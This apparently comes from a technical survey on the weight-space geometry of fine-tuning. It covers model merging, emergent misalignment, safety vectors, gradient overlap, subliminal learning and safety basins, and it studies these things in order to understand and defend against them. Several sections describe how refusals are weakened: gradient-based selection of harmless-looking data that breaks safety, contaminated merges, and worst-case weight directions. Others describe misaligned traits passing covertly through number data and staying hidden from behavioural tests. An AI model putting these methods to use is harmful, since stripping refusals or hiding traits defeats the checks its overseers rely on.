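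Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, argue that disentanglement describes the desired outcome without explaining what produces it. They propose that it arises because a good pretrained model uses different internal features for different tasks. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature, and suppose that the output on task A's inputs depends on one set of columns and the output on task B's inputs on another. Training on B then changes only B's columns. A's outputs aren't sensitive to those columns, so B's task vector has no effect on A in the linearised model.

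The proof is sound, but it relies on a strong assumption that Liu and colleagues say rarely holds in practice. If two tasks share a feature, training on one can change how the model performs the other. Liu and colleagues also argue that specialised features should make the columns of the weight matrices orthogonal, and report that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster tightly around 90°. This is weak evidence, because the angles between columns of a random matrix with 768 rows would also typically be only about 2° away from 90°.

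They had more success with a practical method, OrthoReg, which adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix. The penalty is smallest when the columns of the update are orthogonal and have length one. Adding the penalty made task vectors for different tasks more nearly orthogonal, although it is computed separately for each update. In the largest CLIP model, it raised accuracy after adding eight ordinary task vectors from 84.1% to 88.2%. In a variant that fine-tuned only the attention matrices, it lowered accuracy on a subtracted task from 24.9% to 14.7%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by one point.

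Liu and colleagues also report that the merged model kept 100.08% of single-task accuracy with the penalty, up from 89.19% without it, and interpret this as a near-total absence of interference. But dividing the merged accuracies by these shares gives single-task accuracies of roughly 88% with the penalty and 94% without it, so part of the rise seems to come from the penalty making the separate models worse and therefore easier to match. The merged model's absolute accuracy still improved, but by less than the normalised figures.

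### Broad misalignment as a failure of disentanglement

With only one task vector, the second line of the definition becomes

f(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside D

In emergent misalignment, D is a set of coding requests, and x could be a question about making money quickly. The fine-tuned model answers x differently from the original, so the equation fails. In this sense, broad change from a narrow update is a failure of disentanglement.

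This formulation suggests comparing a fine-tuned model with the original on inputs outside the training domain, as EMERGE does. It also shows that a narrow change needs an explanation, because the training loss doesn't reward it. If the equation holds, the pretrained weights must already separate inputs inside the training domain from those outside it.

But the definition treats all changes alike. A model that learned to answer every question in French after fine-tuning on French recipes would fail in the same way, and so would one that had forgotten its arithmetic. The definition therefore can't explain why training on insecure code leads to advice about violence rather than, say, worse spelling, or why, in the original experiment, the same code did much less damage when users asked for it for a class.

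Whether a change counts as a side effect also depends on how we choose D. Harmful financial advice is a side effect if we describe the task as writing insecure code, but not if we describe it as acting like someone who would secretly sabotage a user's software, because then every prompt is inside D. People often want a fine-tune's effects to spread beyond its training examples. Chat Vector, for example, would be useless if it worked only on the subjects covered in chat training.

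The image experiments avoid this difficulty because their tasks use clearly separate inputs, such as handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Requests for code and requests for advice are much more likely to share features, because both involve a user with a problem and an assistant who can help or harm them. In the linearised model, an explanation must show why τ·∇f(x; θ₀) is large for these particular prompts and why it pushes towards harm.

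### Why fine-tunes of one model can be averaged

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by operating on their weights. The simplest way is to average them, which is task arithmetic with equal coefficients:

½(θ₁ + θ₂) = θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂

The average of two good networks may perform poorly. To test a pair, we can measure the loss along the straight line between their weights, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the two losses at its ends. If the ends have losses of 0.30 and 0.34 and the loss peaks at 0.90 in between, the barrier is 0.56. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero.

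Networks trained from different random starting points usually have a high barrier between them, partly because the order of their internal units is arbitrary. Suppose a network has one unit that detects edges and another that detects colour. If we swap the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. But if we average the weights of the original and the swapped copy, both units become the same mixture of edge and colour detector. A layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings, so two independent training runs are very unlikely to end up with the same one.

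Fine-tunes of the same model inherit its ordering, so the edge detector in one still lines up with the edge detector in the other. They also tend to stay close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on the cost of averaging,

L(θ_avg) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve in any direction. Halving the distance between two models cuts the bound to a quarter. For a real language model the bound is very loose, because K reflects the most sensitive direction of all and the difference between two fine-tunes may lie mostly in gentler ones. Song and Zheng acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous explanation for why large pretrained models merge as well as they do.

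The effects of merged fine-tunes seem to add up fairly well inside the network. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) compared the internal features of a model with two added task vectors to those of two models with one each. The first model's features were approximately the sum of the other two models' features.

Linear mode connectivity is defined for a particular loss. Two models can have no barrier between them on a coding test, while refusals or advice change a lot along the same line between their weights. Success on a few benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a merged model behaves elsewhere.

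### Interference, TIES and DARE

Merging fine-tunes is harder when their updates change the same weight in opposite directions. Gradients can also conflict in joint training, but the optimiser can adjust to that during training. In a merge, the conflict has to be resolved afterwards, and the result may differ from a model trained on all the data at once.

Two popular methods edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES (Yadav et al., 2023) sets the smallest-magnitude entries of each task vector to zero, picks a sign for each position from the sum of the remaining entries, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE (Yu et al.) sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p.

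The table shows both methods applied to two task vectors with four entries each. TIES keeps the three largest entries of each vector. DARE uses p = 0.5, so it doubles the entries it keeps. In this random draw, it keeps entries 1 and 4 of the first vector and entries 2 and 3 of the second.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_A | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| τ_B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
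| Plain average | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| τ_A after trimming | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| τ_B after trimming | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chosen sign | + | + | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| τ_A after DARE | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| τ_B after DARE | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average after DARE | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two vectors conflict at entry 2, where the plain average nearly cancels them out. TIES keeps τ_B's full value there and discards τ_A's. It chooses the sign by adding up the entries, so their sizes matter as well as their signs, although people often describe the choice as a majority vote. One entry of 0.9 outweighs two entries of −0.4, so a fine-tune with a large update can override several with smaller ones.

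DARE avoids the conflict here by luck. Another draw could keep entry 2 in both vectors, and the mean result over many draws is the plain average. The method relies on redundancy because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights. The effects of dropping some changes at random and scaling up the rest therefore mostly cancel, as long as no single weight matters too much.

DARE is another example of why the norm of an update is a poor guide to its effect. With p = 0.9, DARE makes the expected squared norm ten times larger but leaves the expected value of every entry unchanged. Its random mask also usually raises the rank of a low-rank update. If the model still does its task about as well, neither the norm nor the rank determined its performance.

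In their 2026 survey, Song and Zheng give reasons to doubt that sign conflicts are the main problem. They report an evaluation of six merging methods on four open language models. Only plain task arithmetic reliably improved performance, and newer methods often made the models markedly worse. Song and Zheng also describe work by Cao and colleagues on merges that collapse whichever method is used. The collapse correlated strongly with how much the models' internal activations differed, but hardly at all with how often their weight changes disagreed in sign.

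This makes sense if we think of an update as acting on activations. Adding two updates with opposite signs at many weights does little harm if they respond to different inputs, while adding two that agree in sign almost everywhere can push an activation much too far. Comparing individual weights can't distinguish these cases. Other work in the survey found that the properties that predict a good merge vary a lot between methods, but that the overlap between the updates' subspaces and the alignment of their gradients were useful predictors for all of them.

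### Safety vectors and contaminated merges

If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals by moving it in some direction, we could try moving it back. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version of this RESTA. They assume that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful task vector and also takes away some multiple λ of a safety vector:

θ_fine-tuned = θ_chat + δ_task − λδ_safe

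Adding γδ_safe to the fine-tuned weights then leaves a safety loss of only (λ − γ)δ_safe.

To find the safety vector, δ_safe, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. They didn't use the simpler method of subtracting the base model from the chat model because that difference also contains everything the chat model learned about being helpful. They made one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, then added half of the matching vector to each model fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, on code, or on maths.

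On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. The models kept most of their task performance. The drops were larger on the researchers' own set of 550 questions, but the 100 training questions came from that set, so the other three sets are a fairer test.

The results show that one vector can restore refusals after several kinds of fine-tuning. They don't establish the equation behind the method, because adding a strong push towards refusal could reduce unsafe answers even if fine-tuning had damaged safety in some other way. A direct test would measure how much of each fine-tuning update lies along −δ_safe. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested only harmful requests, so it's unclear whether a safety vector would help with emergent misalignment.

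Changing the weights alone may not be enough to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) corrects the weights with a task vector and also corrects the model's activations during use. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2 complied 42.4% of the time before any change, 24.9% with the weight correction and 11.8% with both.

Merging in an unsafe model can also make the merged model less safe, as Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in 2024 (in a paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026). Bhardwaj's equation may explain how this happens. If we average a safe fine-tune with one that has lost λδ_safe, the merged model still lacks ½λδ_safe. Averaging halves the damage to the weights, but refusals may not recover in proportion.

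TIES could make this worse. If the safe fine-tune barely changed the weights that matter for refusals, trimming removes its small entries there. Only the unsafe changes are then left at those weights, so they enter the merge at full size, as τ_B did at entry 3 in the table. A plain average would have roughly halved them.

A merge can weaken safety even when neither model was trained to be harmful. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, in proportions from 10 to 90%. Scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, got worse as the share of the base model grew, and levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62% for Qwen. Mixing seems to have weakened the models' restraint without adding hazardous knowledge.

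The paper also argues that such a mixture must be at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Its measurements broadly fit that claim, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. A model's behavior changes nonlinearly between two points in weight space, so a model halfway between them can behave worse than either.

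## Gradient overlap and negative transfer between tasks

Merging combines updates after training, but one task can interfere with another as early as the first training step. A short calculation shows when this will happen.

### The first-order rule

Let g_A be the gradient of task A's loss and g_B the gradient of task B's loss, both at the current weights θ. A step of size η on task A changes the weights by −ηg_A. To estimate the effect on B, we multiply each weight's change by the rate at which B's loss rises with that weight, then add up the results:

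L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η(g_A · g_B)

Take a model with two weights, g_A = (2, 1) and η = 0.1. The step lowers A's own loss by about 0.1 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.5. Its effect on B depends on B's gradient:

| Task B | g_B | g_A · g_B | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.4 |
| Neutral | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicting | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.3 |

Negative transfer is closely related to gradient overlap. In the linearised model, the overlap ∇f(x′)·∇f(x) determines how far training on one input moves the output on another, and the losses determine whether each output should rise or fall. When the overlap is positive, training on one task helps the other if both require a higher output, but harms it if one requires a higher output and the other a lower one.

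The rule is accurate only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. Curvature can raise B's loss even when the dot product is zero.

### Conflicting gradients

The rule is useful in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced a method called PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). Two gradients conflict if their cosine similarity is negative. PCGrad then removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

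g_A′ = g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

For the conflicting task in the table, g_A′ = (2, 1) + 0.6 × (−2, 1) = (0.8, 1.6), which is orthogonal to g_B. A step along g_A′ lowers A's loss by 0.32 instead of 0.5, but no longer raises B's. PCGrad changes only gradients that conflict, so a step for one task can still lower another's loss.

Several variants followed. According to *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024), Gradient Sign Dropout randomly sets one of two conflicting gradients to zero, while Gradient Vaccine can also align gradients more closely when they already agree. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks. The paper's method, CAGrad, is designed to lower every task's loss as well as the average.

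All these methods need a gradient for each task they protect, whereas narrow fine-tuning normally computes gradients only for its own task.

Multi-task researchers call it negative transfer when training on one task makes a model worse at another. Forgetting is narrower, because the model must have been better at the other task before. Suppose a model trained only on task B scores 85% on B, while a model trained on tasks A and B together never gets above 80% on B. The second model shows negative transfer without forgetting. If the first model then trains on A and drops to 80% on B, it has forgotten some of B.

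Emergent misalignment is negative transfer if task B is giving good advice, because training on insecure code makes the model worse at it. If we instead define B as giving harmful advice, the same training makes the model better at B, so the transfer is positive and so is g_A·g_B. Under this second definition, the model need not have forgotten how to give good advice. Researchers can check the sign of g_A·g_B by writing harmful answers and computing their gradient.

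### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the rule to find ordinary training examples that weaken a model's refusals. They filtered explicitly harmful material out of Alpaca and Dolly, then searched what was left. For each remaining example z, they computed the gradient g(z) of the loss on the first ten tokens of the answer, which usually show whether a model is complying or refusing. They scaled each gradient to length one because the method otherwise favoured short answers.

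They also computed two average gradients from ten harmful requests. One, g_harm, came from answers that complied, and the other, g_safe, came from refusals of the same requests. They ranked the ordinary examples by

g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 with the highest scores. They then tested it on 520 harmful instructions and counted responses with the highest harm rating:

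| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest-scoring examples | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest-scoring examples | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model had a rate of 0%, and training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. The best-chosen harmless examples therefore did about as much damage. Many of them were lists, bullet points or maths questions, and even randomly chosen maths data did more damage than random instructions.

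Subtracting g_safe was essential. Ranking Alpaca by g_harm alone produced a rate of 53.1% from the lowest-scoring examples, higher than the 46.6% from the highest-scoring ones. On Dolly, the corresponding rates were 47.9% and 4.9%. A likely reason is that the gradients for complying with a request and refusing it have a lot in common, because both responses are fluent English replies to the same text. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes what they share and leaves what separates compliance from refusal.

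Choosing examples by how similar their activations were to those of harmful examples gave 71.0% on Alpaca, slightly more than the gradient method, but only 31.8% on Dolly.

### Good behaviour in the wrong context

Training can also teach a habit that is fine in one setting and harmful in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested this with three sets of 1,000 training examples:

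- advice to keep or share data where that is appropriate, such as research data, tested on questions about users' private data
- selecting animals by sex for breeding, tested on questions about gender equality among people
- factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, tested on questions about people's physical safety

Fine-tuning four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights raised their share of misaligned answers from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy, depending on the model. On physical safety, the Qwen models went from under 7% to 17 or 18%. The Llama models already gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the physical safety questions, and their rates rose by at most 6.3 percentage points.

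The damage was mostly confined to the matching domain. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on those questions would have missed the problem. Adding good answers from the affected domain helped, but mixing in general safety data didn't reliably help with privacy, even with four safety examples for every training example.

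The gradient rule could explain this difference. Learning to refuse a request for a weapon probably has little gradient overlap with giving advice about app data, while learning to give good advice about app data has a lot. Bakman and colleagues measured activations instead of gradients and found that the original model's activations were very similar for the test and training questions, and that fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for emergent misalignment.

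However, the rates come from a test designed to produce confusion, in which a language model wrote each question to match a training example. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above those of the original models.

### Well-learned tasks spread misalignment further

Transfer also depends on the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prompt's domain, such as medicine or finance, from its task, such as giving advice or summarising. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one combination of domain and task, then tested them on the others. Misalignment spread more readily to a new domain with the same task than to a new task in the same domain.

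The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on an artificial language to find out whether the difficulty of a task matters. Each task had two coherent answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence, and they arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. They trained the model to give the aligned answer in every domain, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer in one.

The better the aligned model had been at a task, the more the misaligned answer spread to other domains. This is partly because difficult tasks were also harder to misalign in the training domain. Dividing the spread by the effect in that domain weakened the trend but didn't eliminate it.

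They suggest that a model uses the same computations in every domain for a task it has learned well, but more domain-specific ones for a task it has learned poorly. Shared computations would make the gradients from different domains overlap more. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the gradients, and they saw the trend in only six artificial tasks, in which neither answer was actually harmful.

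Pretraining data also mattered for difficult tasks. When the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread for the hardest task roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

### The first step on insecure code

Nadaf applied the rule to emergent misalignment directly, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A judge's misalignment rate has no usable gradient, so task B needs a different measure. Nadaf paired each test question qᵢ with a misaligned answer aᵢ⁺ and an aligned answer aᵢ⁻ of similar length, and defined the log-probability margin as

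M(θ) = average over i of [log p(aᵢ⁺ | qᵢ) − log p(aᵢ⁻ | qᵢ)]

If a question's misaligned answer has a log-probability of −60 and its aligned answer has one of −50, the margin is −10. If training changes these to −58 and −51, the margin rises to −7. The aligned answer is still about 1,100 times as likely as the misaligned one, so the margin can rise a lot before the model gives any misaligned answers.

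Nadaf trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, so the direction of the step is −sign(∇L). The dot product of this direction with ∇M estimates how much the step raises the margin.

Nadaf compared insecure code with the educational version of the same code. The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the educational version did in 69% of 75 prompt clusters, each containing the answers to one prompt. The difference was small, about 7% of the rise that both versions produced.

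Nadaf then trained on each dataset for 375 steps. The clusters whose margins rose most on the first step tended to have the largest rises later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The slope of this relationship was almost the same at steps 20 and 375. But most of the correlation reflects how easily each cluster's margin moves, whatever the training data. The educational code also raised the average margin.

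A bigger problem is that a high cosine similarity with the margin's gradient is not a sign of harmful data. The first step on insecure code had a similarity of 0.0192, compared with 0.0233 for ordinary harmless chat and 0.0316 for insecure code scrambled so that the answers no longer fitted the prompts. All three are thousands of times larger than the 0.0000029 for a random direction, so training on almost any real text seems to push the margin up.

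The first gradient differs with the purpose of a request even when the code is the same, but in these runs it didn't predict which dataset would cause more misalignment. The judged answers showed no more misalignment after training on insecure code than after training on the educational version.

### Subliminal learning

A model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before a conversation, they told the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls. They asked this "teacher" to continue sequences of numbers and kept 10,000 correctly formatted replies. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal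 more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the system prompt had no comparable effect.

Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers also filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Almost 10% of the student's answers to eight neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. The questions included an instruction to reply with a list of words, which made them more like the number task, so this rate isn't comparable with those from the usual format. In another experiment, the student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to maths problems, filtered to remove any sign of misalignment, and about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned.

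Hidden references to owls or violence in the numbers probably don't explain the effect. The numbers had no such effect when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of training on them, and students built on a different model from the teacher's didn't reliably acquire the trait. Traits did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but both reportedly started from the same weights.

### Why a shared starting point matters

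Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. Suppose that the teacher and student both start at θ₀. The teacher takes a small gradient step εΔ_T on any loss L_T, where Δ_T = −∇L_T(θ₀). The student then takes one gradient step along Δ_S to imitate the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. If ε is small enough,

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

If the dot product isn't zero, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss, L_T, even if the inputs are unrelated to that loss.

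The reason is easiest to see with one output and a squared-error loss. On an input x, the teacher's step changes its output by about ε∇f(x)·Δ_T. To close this gap, the student moves along

Δ_S = 2ε(∇f(x)·Δ_T)∇f(x)

The dot product with the teacher's step is therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = 2ε(∇f(x)·Δ_T)²

which can't be negative because it contains a square. For example, suppose that training a two-weight model to prefer owls gives Δ_T = (1, 2), with ε = 0.1, and that ∇f(x) on a number prompt is (3, 0). The teacher's output on that prompt rises by 0.3, and the student moves along (1.8, 0). The dot product is 1.8, so by copying the number output, the student has also moved towards the owl preference.

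If the two models start from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs comes from that initial difference, so closing the gap doesn't necessarily move the student along Δ_T.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. It also covers only a single step with the teacher's full outputs, while the real experiments used many steps and filtered samples. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the gradient overlap lasts over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They gave a small image classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55.3% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

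The gradient for copying had a positive dot product with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of steps, although their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. Kitkana and Arora then ran PCGrad in reverse, removing the part of the copying gradient that helped with digits whenever the dot product was positive. The student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. A very weak overlap therefore caused essentially all of the transfer in this network.

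*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the same one-step result and shows that the student loses much of the shared signal when it copies too few extra outputs. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that a student copying more extra outputs recovered almost all of the teacher's accuracy.

In the formula for Δ_S·Δ_T, the data enter only through ∇f(x), which sets how much of the teacher's change passes to the student. Askin and colleagues found a similar division between the roles of data and teacher in language models. In one experiment, a Llama-3.1-8B student wrote its own answers, and a misaligned teacher only scored how likely each token was. Students gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time after training on a broad set of harmless prompts and 24.5% of the time after training on maths problems, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the researchers varied the teacher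 and the source of the answers separately, the teacher largely determined the tasks and domains in which the student became misaligned.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works in language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student model mainly learns a steering vector, an activation direction that changes behaviour when added to the residual stream. Telling the teacher model that it loves cats shifts its activations by a roughly constant vector, and students trained on numbers it then wrote learned a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred to the student. Resetting the student's activations along its learned vector removed over half of the effect.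 Preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't steer the original model generally didn't transfer.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. The effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank that varied by animal (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

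The findings behind these two accounts overlap. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues found that below rank 64, the adapter's first singular vector alone reproduced most of the effect. They disagree largely about whether to call this dependence on low rank a mechanism or an artefact. The null results with full fine-tuning don't contradict the theorem, since the effect could be present but too small to notice. They also don't show what happened in the original GPT-4.1 experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

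*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) challenges the steering-vector account more directly. In its experiments, students imitated a steering vector if the researchers had steered the teacher with one, but not if they had given the teacher a system prompt, even though students of prompted teachers acquired the trait about as strongly or more strongly. The conflict may come partly from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues compared students with the shift that the system prompt itself caused, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from prompts asking about each animal.

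Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared. This made the effect 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. The result suggests that much of the signal comes from arbitrary connections in the weights, which would also explain why it rarely passes between different models.

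Studies also disagree about whether the trait transfers under plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found that it didn't, even though plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam. They attribute this to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which mask the weak signal unless the optimiser scales those gradients down. They also mention concurrent work in which plain gradient descent did transfer the trait after tuning, but they couldn't reproduce that result.

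Adam can also store the signal in its running average of past gradients, which affects later steps. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only this average from a student trained on owl numbers into a matched student trained on neutral ones. The second student's outputs didn't change at first, but its weights and activations drifted during later training on data without the owl signal. In a related experiment, transferring the same stored difference lowered the preference for owls in one specially designed course of later training, raised it in another and had almost no effect in a third, so a rule based on a single gradient step can't capture its effect.

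A trait can also survive repeated copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a series of fresh copies, each on numbers generated by the one before. The original fine-tuned model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal, the first copy in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth copy never mentioned owls, so a behavioural test would have missed the trait, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question.

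## Safety basins, curvature and drift during training

The first-order rule describes one small step, but the effect of a whole fine-tuning run also depends on how behaviour varies across the surrounding region of weight space.

### Slicing a loss landscape

A loss landscape is the loss treated as a height above every point in weight space. Nobody can plot a surface over seven billion axes, so researchers choose a direction d, move the model along it and plot a score at each point:

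f(α) = S(θ + αd)

The score S can be a loss or another measure, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model answers. Using two directions gives a surface instead of a curve. The loss barrier between two fine-tunes comes from a one-dimensional slice along the line between them.

A slice shows only what happens along the chosen direction. A random direction gives a general impression of the model's surroundings, while the line from a model to its fine-tuned version shows what happens between the two. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) used both in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They scaled each random direction so that its norm in every layer equalled the norm of that layer's weights. Moving by α = 0.1 therefore changes a layer with norm 50 by 5 and a layer with norm 20 by 2. This scaling makes slices of different models easier to compare.

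### The safety basin

Peng's group tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B. They moved each model's weights along a random direction and, at each point, gave the model 80 harmful requests. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no stock refusal phrase. Close to the original weights, the models refused as reliably as before, and the researchers named this flat region a safety basin. Beyond it, the refusal rate collapsed almost at once. Scores on maths, history and policy questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on either side.

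Peng and colleagues also summarized the basin in a single number, VISAGE, which is 100 minus the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. They conclude that VISAGE measures how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning, but this comparison has only two models, and both lost most of their refusals. The score also depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Removing the default prompt from an earlier Mistral model cut its VISAGE from 74.1 to 20.8.

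To see how fine-tuning breaks refusals, the researchers trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs (passes through the data) and saved the model after each one. They projected the saved models onto the line from the starting weights to the final ones. A random slice would have missed the path, because an update is nearly orthogonal to almost any random direction. Each epoch moved the model further along the line, and by the end of the fifth it was outside the safety basin and answered 95.4% of the 520 harmful requests. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed inside the basin.

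Saying that a fine-tuned model has left the safety basin doesn't explain why it stopped refusing. The basin is defined as the region of weight space where the model still refuses, so any model that stops refusing has left it. The explanation has to come from the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

### Wide in most directions, narrow in a few

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model can move in two directions before it becomes unsafe. The alignment direction runs from the base model to the chat model, and the harmful direction is the update from fine-tuning on harmful data.

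| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The AsFT paper calls this a narrow safety basin and proposes a defence that penalises updates that leave the alignment direction. Its rationale is that any movement orthogonal to the alignment direction is dangerous, but the table shows this for only one particular orthogonal direction. Models tolerate long moves along random directions, which are also almost orthogonal to the alignment direction.

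Moving a model's weights along the alignment direction can't be safe indefinitely either, because going backwards leads to the base model, which has no trained refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on a theory that fine-tuning tends to pull models back towards their pretrained behaviour because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data. If so, the weights don't seem to move straight back, since the cosine similarity between harmful updates and the alignment direction in Llama-2 averaged only 0.0006.

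Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in different directions and tested general knowledge, maths, coding and refusals. Along random directions, larger models had wider basins, while the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a smooth slope instead. They then used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction at the same norm. Along that direction, every ability collapsed in every model at the smallest distance they plotted, so the robustness that larger models had to random changes did not extend to the worst ones.

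Real fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B fell between these extremes:

- Along the direction to Qwen's own long-context version, the slice resembled a random one.
- Along the update from one epoch on Alpaca, the basin was narrower and its sides steeper.
- Along the update from ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers, refusals collapsed quickly, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up.

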